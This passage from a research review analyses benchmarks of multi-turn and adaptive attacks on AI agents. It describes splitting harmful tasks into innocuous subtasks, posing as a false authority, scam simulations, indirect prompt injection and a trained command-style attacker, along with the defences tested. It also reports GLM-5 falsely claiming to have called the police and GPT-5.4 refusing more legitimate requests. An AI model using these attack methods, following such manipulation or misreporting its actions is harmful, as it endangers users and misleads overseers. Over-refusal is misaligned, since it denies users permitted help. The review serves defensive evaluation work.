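| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. It rose by only five points for Gemini 3 Flash, which is about the margin of error for scores like these. All five models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

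### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts

Ayush Tarun says in *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, EPFL's own account of the research, that the team expected multi-turn attacks to do better but was surprised by how much better they did. The size of the difference is the hardest part to interpret, because the single-prompt score comes from one message, while the STING score is the best of up to ten strategies with up to ten turns each. Talokar and colleagues don't report a control in which the single-prompt attacker also gets many attempts.

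As a rough calculation, suppose that a score of 35.1 meant a 35.1% chance of completing the whole task. Three independent tries would then raise Qwen3-Next from 35.1 to 72.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need between two and three tries, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash fewer than two. STING had up to ten, so extra attempts could in principle explain the whole gain.

Resending the same prompt probably wouldn't have this effect, because the target models ran at temperature 0 wherever possible, which makes their answers nearly repeatable. Only GPT-5.1 had to run at 1. A fairer control would send ten differently worded single messages. The researchers could do a small version of this with the existing data by reporting the best score across the four wordings of each behaviour.

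Extra attempts also have to be suited to agents. Talokar and colleagues gave X-Teaming, one of the automated attacks on chat models in *MT-JailBench*, access to the same agents and up to five strategies per prompt. It scored 27.0 on Qwen3-Next, below the 35.1 for a single plain prompt. They attribute this to its design for chat. A chat attack stops once the model produces harmful text, but an agent can produce that text without making the tool calls that earn an AgentHarm score.

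*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) offers better evidence that dividing a task matters, because its comparison doesn't involve retries. The researchers gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, once as a single request and once as a series of subtasks averaging about six per task. GPT-4o divided the tasks in advance, and separate safety classifiers judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask, so the agent could see earlier work only through its effects on files and databases.

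Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given each one whole, but 42.7–68.3% of the divided versions. Their refusal rates fell from 88.3–96.4% to 5.5–16.6%. Most of the remaining failures were errors in carrying out the work, so more capable agents might complete more of these tasks.

This attacker didn't adapt, and the agent never saw a conversation build up. So the increase must come from how dividing the task hides its purpose, and perhaps from the subtasks being easier to carry out.

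The same thing may explain much of STING's gain. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacker and both judges with a weaker model, the average score on Qwen3-Next across three languages hardly changed. When they replaced the strategist as well, the score fell from about 70 to 59. Different phases of the weaker strategist's plans more often used the same tools. Dividing the goal well seems to matter more than replying skillfully to the agent, although the experiment didn't include an attacker that couldn't adapt at all.

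An average gain can also hide large differences between techniques. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, the advantage of multi-turn attacks came almost entirely from one category of attack. That category caused 112 unauthorised transfers in 2,183 multi-turn attempts and 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts. False claims of authority caused 13 in 17,666 multi-turn attempts and 5 in 18,885 single-turn attempts. The paper therefore recommends reporting results by technique.

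### Measuring how soon an attack succeeds

Since the number of attempts matters so much, Talokar and colleagues also measure how many strategies an attacker needs to succeed. They call this the time to first jailbreak, S, where S = 3 means the third strategy was the first to succeed. If none succeeds within the budget, S is infinite.

The discovery curve gives the share of prompts for which the attacker has succeeded by each point:

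Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s).

This is the any-of-K rate for every K up to the budget, with strategies as the tries. To reduce the curve to one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values. They call the result Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

RMJD(S_max) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max),

where S_max is the largest number of strategies allowed. Consider two hypothetical agents with a budget of five strategies:

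| Strategies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2.90 |
| Agent B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 1.65 |

Both agents have an attack success rate of 60%, but attackers usually succeed much sooner against agent A. RMJD is the average number of points per prompt, where a prompt scores five points if it succeeds on the first strategy, one if it succeeds on the fifth, and none if it never succeeds. Dividing RMJD by the budget gives the average height of the curve, which is 58% for agent A and 33% for agent B.

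Agent B has the lower RMJD but isn't necessarily safer. Agent A's curve is flat after the second strategy, so it may reliably refuse the remaining goals. Agent B's curve is still rising by 15 points per strategy when the test ends, and by the tenth strategy it could be well above agent A's. Against a patient attacker, the slope of the curve near the end of the test may matter more than RMJD.

RMJD also counts strategies, not turns, so a strategy that works in three turns counts the same as one that takes ten. In the STING results, RMJD ranked the models in much the same order as the AgentHarm score did, with Qwen3-Next the most vulnerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least.

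The method comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) had already applied it to conversations with chat models, counting the turns until a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. Talokar and colleagues estimate the discovery curve with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard technique whose main advantage is that it can handle cases that drop out early. Every STING run continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit, so here the estimate is the share of prompts that have succeeded so far.

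### Why the success rate and the score can disagree

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar AgentHarm scores under STING, but the attack success rate is 15 percentage points higher for GPT-5.1. When the prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7, while the attack success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%.

Talokar and colleagues found that some agents completed phases from their own knowledge without calling a tool. These answers passed the completion checker but earned little credit in the score. By contrast, Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu made enough of the expected tool calls to score well, but it used the tools imperfectly, so the results didn't serve the attacker's purpose.

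The two measures are closely correlated overall (r = 0.96), and the researchers recommend reporting both. Neither quite measures harm done, because an attack can succeed by producing text alone, as with a chat model, and an agent can earn partial credit for steps that would do no damage unless it finished the task.

The success rate also depends on the accuracy of the two judges. People checked their verdicts in Urdu and Telugu, the languages in the study with the least training data. In 56 samples, the completion checker found 97% of the completed phases and never marked an incomplete phase as complete. In 83 samples, the refusal detector was right 96% of the time when it flagged a refusal, but it found only 71% of the refusals.

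Talokar and colleagues conclude that the detector is too strict and that the true success rates may be higher. On the usual definition, however, a recall of 0.71 means the detector missed 29% of refusals, which would make it too lenient. A missed refusal would still have to get past the completion checker, so it probably wouldn't count as a success. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a later automated test of agents, is more cautious and counts a case only if two different models confirm it.

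### Language and reasoning effort

Earlier research found that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data made chat models more likely to comply. Talokar and colleagues ran STING on three models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, and found no consistent effect of this kind.

The study compared each language with English using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.5 for French would mean that, among goals that had resisted every strategy so far, the next strategy was about 1.5 times as likely to succeed in French as in English. Five of the 18 ratios differed clearly from 1. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences.

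Each model scored about as well on harmless tasks in every language, which is evidence against the possible explanation that the agents were more willing but less able to help in some languages. Writing the plans in the language of the attack instead of English changed the scores by at most 2.2 points.

EPFL adds that attacks could become "dramatically more successful" when attackers switched languages between stages. The paper's figures instead come from combining separate attacks in the seven languages and keeping the best result for each prompt. This raised GPT-5.1's attack success rate from 44% to 77% and its score from 34 to 57. But the combined attacker had seven times as many attempts, and without seven runs in English for comparison, the increase can't be attributed to language. It does show how much more attempts can change a score, since the 23-point rise is more than twice GPT-5.1's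 increase from using STING instead of single prompts.

More reasoning made agents somewhat safer, but not consistently. The version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering scored 8 to 11 points lower than the standard version in the three languages tested, but its attack success rate in English was slightly higher, at 87.5% against 85.2%. GPT-5.1 had its highest scores with reasoning off and its lowest with medium effort. High effort was one to three points worse than medium in each language, but this difference is within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that too much reasoning is harmful.

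### A safety prompt and a filter

Talokar and colleagues tested two simple defences. One was a paragraph in the agent's instructions telling it to refuse if the request or the whole conversation clearly revealed a plan to cause harm. The other was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that checks each user message for signs of a jailbreak or injection and blocks the agent if it finds any.

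With up to five strategies per prompt, the safety prompt cut Qwen3-Next's harmful-task score by an average of 37% across the seven languages. The filter cut it by 3.8% in English and by less than 1% on average in the other languages. Such a small effect is to be expected from a filter that looks for suspicious messages, because STING's strategist designs each phase to look harmless.

Even with the safety prompt, the agents did a lot of harmful work. Qwen3-Next's score in English fell from 67.8 to about 41, which is still higher than its score of 35.1 for single prompts with no defence. The prompt also affected some models more than others, cutting Gemini 3 Flash's score in English by 41% but GPT-5.1's by only 14%.

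Both defenses appeared to disrupt benign tasks only slightly. The safety prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's score on these tasks by about 6%, and the filter blocked two benign prompts. A stricter classifier, Llama Guard, rejected 47.2% of benign prompts in a preliminary check, so the researchers left it out of the main tests. The safety prompt instructs the agent to look for suspicious patterns across a conversation, but all the benign tasks were single prompts, so its effect on long, legitimate sessions remains unknown.

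### Simulated scammers

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) simulates an AI personal assistant with access to payment, shopping, work and other apps. The agent's user is honest, and the attacker is someone else who contacts the agent. GPT-5.4 plays this attacker, a scammer who might pose as a relative or a colleague, builds trust, and then makes increasingly large requests. The scammer can change tactics after a refusal. An attack succeeds if the logs show that the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away sensitive information such as a password.

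There are 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. On the Chinese tasks, attack success rates against 11 models ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On average, the agents verified only about 14.5% of the scammer's claims that they could have checked, for example by contacting the relative.

Some models did very differently in English than in Chinese. GPT-5.4's rate was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. From this, He and colleagues conclude that resistance to social engineering depends on language. However, they wrote the Chinese and English tasks separately, with different apps and social settings, so the difference may come from the scams rather than the language. STING, by contrast, used the same goals in every language.

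He and colleagues also tried a safety prompt on two models. It cut GLM-5's attack success rate from 61.8% to 36.9%, a relative reduction close to the one for Qwen3-Next in the STING tests. But GLM-5 also made more false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had called the police when it hadn't. These claims rose from 187 to 221 over 160 conversations.

GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1% of the 160 scams without the safety prompt and only one with it. But the prompt also raised its refusals of legitimate requests from an already high 45% to 55%. This increase is much larger than the one in the STING experiments, probably because the benign tasks in *SEA* were harder to tell from attacks. They are requests for money or help from real contacts, much like the scammers' requests. Tests whose benign tasks don't resemble the attacks can underestimate how often a defence blocks legitimate requests.

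### New attacks and replayed ones

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of five agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. An automated attacker sent the team messages for up to ten turns, posing, for example, as a manager or a supplier, and received a summary of the effects after each turn. The attack succeeded if the simulator showed that the plant had lost a critical safety function, so no language model had to judge the result.

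The study includes both new attacks, in which the attacker responded to the team it was facing, and replays of 149 recorded attacks. These gave opposite rankings for two models:

| Model running the team | New attacks | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |

The models differ clearly under the new attacks, but by only four sessions in the replays. Both rates were lower in the replays, which is consistent with a loss of adaptation. However, the replays were a selected set with a different mix of conditions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adaptation exactly. The paper's headline range of 8.7% to 12.1%, for four models, comes from the replays, so using it to estimate the risk from a live attacker could give a figure that is far too low.

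Lee and colleagues also report that the same defences can help one model and hurt another. With ten extra guardrails turned on, the success rate of new attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% on GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, so the results support the weaker conclusion that guardrails which protect one model may do little for another.

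### How well simulated attackers represent real ones

Two 2026 studies, *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compare simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Both studies concern ordinary customers, and a simulated attacker could differ from a real one in other ways.

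An ordinary simulated customer is still a useful baseline. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested airline agents that had to follow company policy. An attacker that studied the policy and planned around it succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the standard τ-bench customer, who wasn't trying to manipulate the agent. More than half of the attacker's success rate might therefore be due to the agent applying its policy badly even without an attack.

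Simulated attackers may also be weaker than skilled people, especially at planning. He et al. designed scams with anti-fraud specialists and spent about an hour on each. Against Qwen3-8B, these scams succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a language model. The models were given only a subject area and a difficulty level, so the comparison exaggerates the human advantage. But the models' scams often failed for basic reasons, such as asking for unrealistic sums without building up to them. STING leaves all planning to a language model, so a low STING score may partly reflect poor plans.

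## Attacks that reach the agent through outside content and other agents

An honest user may ask an agent to read an email, a form or a web page that an attacker wrote. The attacker usually can't converse with the agent this way, but may be able to submit another document if the first fails. Security Arena, the benchmark described in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measures how much an attacker gains from retrying. Devina Jain, David Hartmann and Chuan Li of Lambda, an AI computing company, published it in July 2026.

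### How Security Arena works

Each of the 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job, gives the attacker control of one input, and defines what counts as a failure. In one, the model makes the final decision on a conference paper whose review scores are too low for acceptance. The attacker writes the authors' rebuttal and wins if the model accepts the paper. In another, the model is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker wins if the model reveals it. Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection and six involve leaks of private data. In some, including the password scenario, the model receives the attacker's text as a request rather than a document.

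A language model plays the attacker. Each battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first success. After every round, the attacker sees the defender's reply and some feedback from the scorer. The defender starts a new one-turn session each round, so a false context can't build up in its history. Any gain over the 15 rounds comes from the attacker having more attempts and learning from them.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. There were five battles for every combination of attacker, defender and scenario, or 945 in total.

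### One round and fifteen

This is the attack success rate (ASR) against each defender, depending on how many rounds the attacker gets:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test limited to one round would have found 3 failures, while 15 rounds found 108. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, so the last row isn't an upper limit. Opus and GPT-5.4 swap ranks between rounds 10 and 15, but the final difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

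These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything, because the overall first-round rate of 0.3% comes from only three successes. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 5% of the time, compared with the actual 11.4%. But the true rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would raise the 5% to about 13%.

Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and defenders. Every attacker had 15 attempts per battle. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't (p < 0.001). Opus was the attacker in 11 of those 13 wins, so the result mostly shows what one capable attacker can do with its history.

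The attackers without history also had no record of their earlier attempts, and may have kept sending similar attacks. The control therefore can't distinguish between learning from the replies and avoiding repetition. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, attributes its attacker's gains to information about what the model rejected and why.

Success rates also depend on the attacker. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%, though GPT-5.4 may have lost some by declining to write attacks. In a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence for indirect prompt injection. They write that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By late 2026, attacks collected in a public competition succeeded less than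 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Stronger automated attackers still got through, and all the models tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. A rate near zero may therefore mean only that the test used a weak attacker. The actions the attacks tried to trigger were mostly harmless and unrelated to the user's task, so the results show whether a model follows injected instructions, not whether it would do something dangerous.

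Jain and colleagues also report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This is weak evidence for using several attackers, because the three together fought three times as many battles as the best one did alone. The count treats any difference in wording as a distinct input, so it equals the number of battles won. If the best attacker had fought as many battles as all three combined and kept its success rate, it would have won more than they did.

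The results for individual scenarios are a better reason to use a variety of attacker models. Opus was the best at getting vulnerable code approved, winning 13 of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 won none. Gemini was the best at getting a forbidden referral code into replies to customers, winning all 15 battles, while Opus won nine.

### Opposite weaknesses behind the averages

The defenders rank differently in individual scenarios than they do by overall rate, where Opus and GPT-5.4 are about equally secure and Gemini is clearly worse. The table shows how often each defender failed in the password scenario, which tests whether a defender protects a session secret, and in the conference-paper scenario, which tests whether it resists false authority.

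| Scenario | Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session secret | Main test | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Session secret | Repeat with three attackers | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Session secret | July rerun, Opus attacking | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| False authority | Main test | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False authority | Repeat with three attackers | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
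| False authority | July rerun, Opus attacking | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for further tests after seeing the first results. The largest gaps in a small sample are usually exaggerated, but these persisted in new battles. A third apparent weakness, that of GPT-5.4 on a home-automation scenario, was much less convincing when they repeated the test. GPT-5.4 failed 4 times in 60, compared with 0 for Opus and 1 for Gemini.

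The transcripts suggest that the two failures have different causes. In one battle, Opus refused a direct request for the password, then included it in plain text while explaining how a database connection string encodes passwords. It seems to have recognised the secret but lost track of it while doing a legitimate task. In another battle, Gemini read a rebuttal containing supposedly corrected review scores and accepted the paper because of them. Gemini misjudged who had the authority to change the scores, since a paper's authors do not.

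The mix of scenarios can therefore determine which model looks safer. Suppose a benchmark contained only these two scenarios, and each model failed at its rates from the July rerun. With equal numbers of each scenario, the average failure rate would be 32% for Opus and 49% for Gemini. With four secret-keeping cases for every authority case, the same rates would average 51% for Opus and 32% for Gemini.

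An attacker who wants a password may succeed against Opus more than half the time, even though its overall rate is 7.9%. Similarly, GPT-5.3 Codex failed every loss-of-control case in *Boiling the Frog*, which its average did not show. GPT-5.4 did fairly well on both scenarios in the table, but in the July rerun it failed 30 of 60 battles on a third scenario, which tested whether the model would copy a forbidden account number from a meeting transcript into a task list. Opus failed 25 of the 60 battles on that scenario, and Gemini failed 55.

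### Whether remembering the attack helps the defender

In the default setup, the attacker can learn from the defender's replies, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Comparing this with a setup where the defender does have that memory comes close to isolating the effect of a shared conversation history, which most comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks can't do.

For the comparison, Jain and colleagues had Opus attack all three models in three scenarios. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions described a defender that forgets or one that remembers. They ran 54 battles for each combination.

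| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a defender that forgets | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for a defender that remembers | 3.7% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, memory cut the success rate by 26 percentage points (p = 0.01). Most of the reduction came from the meeting-transcript scenario, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the conference-paper scenario. The transcript scenario may differ because a defender that has seen several altered versions of the same transcript has reason to be suspicious.

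The instructions were also wrong for a defender with a memory, because an attacker that expects its earlier messages to be forgotten may contradict them, and the defender can notice. The second set of instructions avoids this problem. With it, the attacker appeared to do better when the defender had a memory, though the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). But this set did worse than the first against both kinds of defender, so it may have been a poor way to attack. A better multi-turn attacker might make more use of a shared history.

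Memory can clearly protect a defender in at least one scenario, which complicates the common view that long conversations wear down a model's safety. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) provides evidence for that view. The study paired each of three open-weight chat models with a persistent attacker, played by another copy of the same model. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so these figures avoid the bias that arises when a test stops at the first successful attack.

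The attacker's messages often became less harmful later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think this suggests that the conversation history matters, perhaps because the model stays consistent with concessions it has already made. They are rightly cautious, since a message that looks innocent can still serve a harmful aim. The experiment used only two harmful requests and one automated judge, and it had no comparison with the earlier turns removed.

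*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length more directly by adding up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding, such as random text or passages from novels, to agent tasks from AgentHarm. With random padding, the refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano, fell from about 80% to 10% for Grok 4 Fast, and stayed high for GPT-5. The paper's results section says Grok's refusal rate only halved, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Grok's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero, so it may have become less able to do harm even as it refused less.

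Long contexts don't affect all agents in the same way, and their content probably matters as well as their length. A model may be more likely to resist an attack if its context contains failed attacks, and more likely to concede if it contains the model's own earlier concessions. Neither study of long contexts tested the effect of failed attacks, and Security Arena's 15 rounds are too few to infer much about very long sessions.

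### An instruction about where information comes from

Gemini accepted the forged scores because it treated a later, less trustworthy part of its input as a correction to an earlier part. Jain and colleagues tried adding a paragraph to the defender's instructions that warned the model about this and told it to trust the main input over later additions that contradicted it. Opus attacked all three models on six scenarios, with 45 battles per scenario both with and without the paragraph.

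| Scenario | Attacker's wins without the paragraph | Attacker's wins with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper (false authority) | 13 | 0 |
| Game shop (false authority) | 10 | 0 |
| Vendor assessment | 6 | 1 |
| Meeting transcript | 30 | 23 |
| Code review | 33 | 28 |
| Session secret | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | **110 of 270** | **70 of 270** |

The overall attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The paragraph stopped every attack in the two false-authority scenarios and made no difference in the session-secret scenario, as one would expect if the two kinds of attack exploit separate weaknesses. The reductions in the other three scenarios are small enough to be due to chance.

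Most of the benefit went to Gemini, where successful attacks fell from 58 of 90 to 27. They fell from 28 to 24 on GPT-5.4 and from 24 to 19 on Opus. One paragraph therefore removed most of the gap between Gemini and the other two. A large difference in ASR between models may partly reflect how well a particular set of instructions suits each model.

The rule could also do harm, because later corrections are often genuine. A model that always trusts the first version of a document might ignore a real change to a meeting time or a price. In a small check that put ten ordinary requests to all three models, 22 of the 30 answers were helpful without the paragraph and 23 with it. But the researchers didn't save the requests, so we can't tell whether any of them involved a genuine correction.

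### Replaying attacks on the same model and on others

Many benchmarks collect attacks that worked on some models and run them on new ones. To see how much this approach misses, Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequence from each of 62 successful battles three times against each of the three defenders.

The replays succeeded against the original defender in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%. An attack that worked once may fail the next time even on the same model, so failing to reproduce a reported failure doesn't show that it has gone away. The replays succeeded against the other two defenders in only 44 of 372 trials, or 12%. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

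The origin of the attacks can therefore bias a comparison. Of the 62 sequences, 38 came from battles against Gemini. Across all 62, the attack success rate is 61% for Gemini, 19% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Opus. Excluding the sequences found against each target lowers these rates to 40%, 7% and 3%. Gemini is still the most vulnerable, but much of its original rate came from attacks written for it. Its corrected rate is the least certain of the three because it rests on 24 sequences, compared with 50 for each of the other models.

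### One model in many harnesses

The competition held the model fixed and varied the harness, the software around it. In March and April 2026, participants submitted 21 attacking and 20 defending harnesses for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The finals had 18,422 battles of up to ten rounds each, on the same 21 scenarios.

The attack success rate ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% across the defending harnesses, excluding battles in which the defender's software failed. The organisers' simple baseline had a rate of 29.6%. The harness with the lowest rate failed in about half of its battles, but the next-best one was reliable and had a rate of 8.5%. Changing the harness could therefore reduce successful attacks on the same model by more than two-thirds compared with the baseline.

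The safer harnesses don't seem to resist attacks by refusing ordinary work. The typical team's harness answered 96.6% of harmless requests helpfully on the first attempt, and attack success rate was barely correlated with helpfulness (r = 0.09). But the harmless requests came from a separate set of ten practice scenarios, and some teams may have changed their harness between the two tests.

The competition originally counted all 838 software failures as wins for the attacker, which widened the range of results across defenders from 26.5 to 44.7 percentage points. A crash isn't a security breach in the usual sense, although frequent crashes make an agent less useful.

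### What counts as a failure in Security Arena

The three leading models had no tools in these tests. They wrote structured text, such as a field listing the actions a home assistant had taken, but no actions were carried out. A program checked the text, which makes the scoring easy to repeat, but some of the checks can fail a model for harmless output. For example, a model fails the meeting-transcript scenario if it puts the forbidden account number into a task, even if the task is to investigate a suspicious transfer. By contrast, *TACT-Bench* (2026), a newer test with an adaptive simulated user, gives the assistant tools and defines the safe final state of the system for each task.

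Some of the checks were also too narrow. Jain and colleagues rescored the main test with a broader check that searched the whole output for protected information, and the attacker's wins rose from 108 to 152. The attack success rate against Opus rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, which put it above GPT-5.4 at 10.8%. Some of the added cases only repeat text that the attacker supplied, so the broader count isn't necessarily better. The abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* on the conference website gives a third set of figures for the 945 battles, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%.

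Five battles per combination is also too few to show that a model is safe in a scenario. In the main test, Opus as attacker never beat Gemini in the game-shop scenario. In the later test of the provenance instruction, it won 10 of 15 battles in that scenario without the instruction.

Jain and colleagues also revised their scenarios during development so that attacks would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and they used GPT models to judge difficulty. A benchmark built this way is useful for comparing defenders, but its average success rate is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

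### An outside agent that negotiates with the user's assistant

Security Arena mostly tests separate messages, but an attacker can also hold a conversation with an agent whose job is to deal with outsiders. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an assistant that plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package for its user by negotiating with a service provider's agent. The assistant can read the user's emails, calendar and financial records, and can send messages or cancel bookings. The provider's agent does its legitimate job but also tries to get private information or steer the assistant into doing something the user doesn't want.

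The benchmark has 611 privacy attacks and 253 security attacks. In one privacy attack, the provider's agent recommended places for climbing and diving, then said it needed the user's medical insurance number to arrange the activities. In a security attack, the user wanted to improve their sports insurance, but the provider's agent presented cancelling the existing policy as a way to avoid paying twice. The assistant cancelled it without checking that the new policy covered the same sports.

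All seven models took part in the travel tests:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
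| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues summarise their results as success rates of 37–88% for privacy attacks and 2–60% for security attacks. These ranges mix results for travel alone with averages over all three domains, which they report for only four of the models. For example, the 37% is Gemini 2.5 Flash's average over all three domains, while its rate for travel alone was 27.6%.

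Here too, a model can be weak against one kind of attack and strong against another. Across all three domains, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private information in 72.9% of privacy attacks, but only 10.7% of security attacks, such as attempts to make it cancel a booking, succeeded. By comparison, o3-mini leaked private information less often (60.4%) but was more vulnerable to security attacks (36.8%).

The researchers conclude that more capable models leak more. The table partly supports this, but a model that completes less of the plan may say less to the provider, which gives it fewer chances to leak. Claude Haiku 3.5's low leak rates are less impressive because it completed only about two-thirds of the plan.

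The harm also varies a lot within each category. Some privacy attacks seek an insurance number, while others succeed if the assistant gives details where a summary would do, such as which city the parents of the user's partner visit from. About 61% of the security attacks try to upsell the user, which is annoying and sometimes expensive but less serious than sending a fraudulent email. The scoring seems fairly reliable, because the judge only had to look for known information or particular actions. One of the researchers found two errors in 40 security verdicts and none in 80 privacy verdicts.

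In the conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the harmful request usually came in the second or third turn, after the provider's agent had been helpful. The provider's agent often described the request as standard procedure, and the assistant didn't question this. But the assistants had no trusted source to check such claims against. The researchers also didn't try making the same request in the first message, so it's unclear from the results how much the helpful start contributed. Telling the assistant to consider whether each disclosure was necessary cut the privacy ASR for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.2% to 43.5%, which is still high.

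### Attackers that learned to give orders

If gradual persuasion were the most effective way to manipulate an agent, an attacker trained only to succeed should discover it. *David vs. Goliath* is a useful test of this. Nellessen and Kachman, of Radboud University, trained a small model called Slingshot to get a larger one to misuse its tools. Slingshot itself could only send messages. It received its main reward when the larger model took the forbidden action, and it saw no human examples of successful attacks.

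The researchers tested Slingshot on 41 new tasks that the larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, nearly always refused. It succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same attacker before training. It learned to send short, forceful instructions rather than use the elaborate social engineering the researchers had expected. When limited to one message of up to 1,024 tokens, it used about 70. Allowing up to three turns made little difference, as the earlier comparison of this study's training runs showed.

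This is good evidence that some agents can be manipulated without persuasion or a long build-up. Some successful multi-turn attacks may work for reasons other than their framing, and a defence against gradual escalation may not cover most of the risk.

The study is weaker evidence that persuasion doesn't work. In the multi-turn version, the attacker could send at most three messages of 64 tokens (roughly 50 words) each, which left little room to build trust. Its reward was also halved if the larger model refused at any point, which discouraged negotiating after a refusal. Commands may also have been easier for a small model to learn than persuasion, even if persuasion would have worked just as well.

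The attack also didn't work on every model. Without further training, Slingshot succeeded 57.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no more than 1% against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. Training accounts for only part of the 56.0%, because an untrained attacker with no special strategy already succeeded 40.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Slingshot succeeded 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injected instructions, but only 11.5% against the model it was based on.

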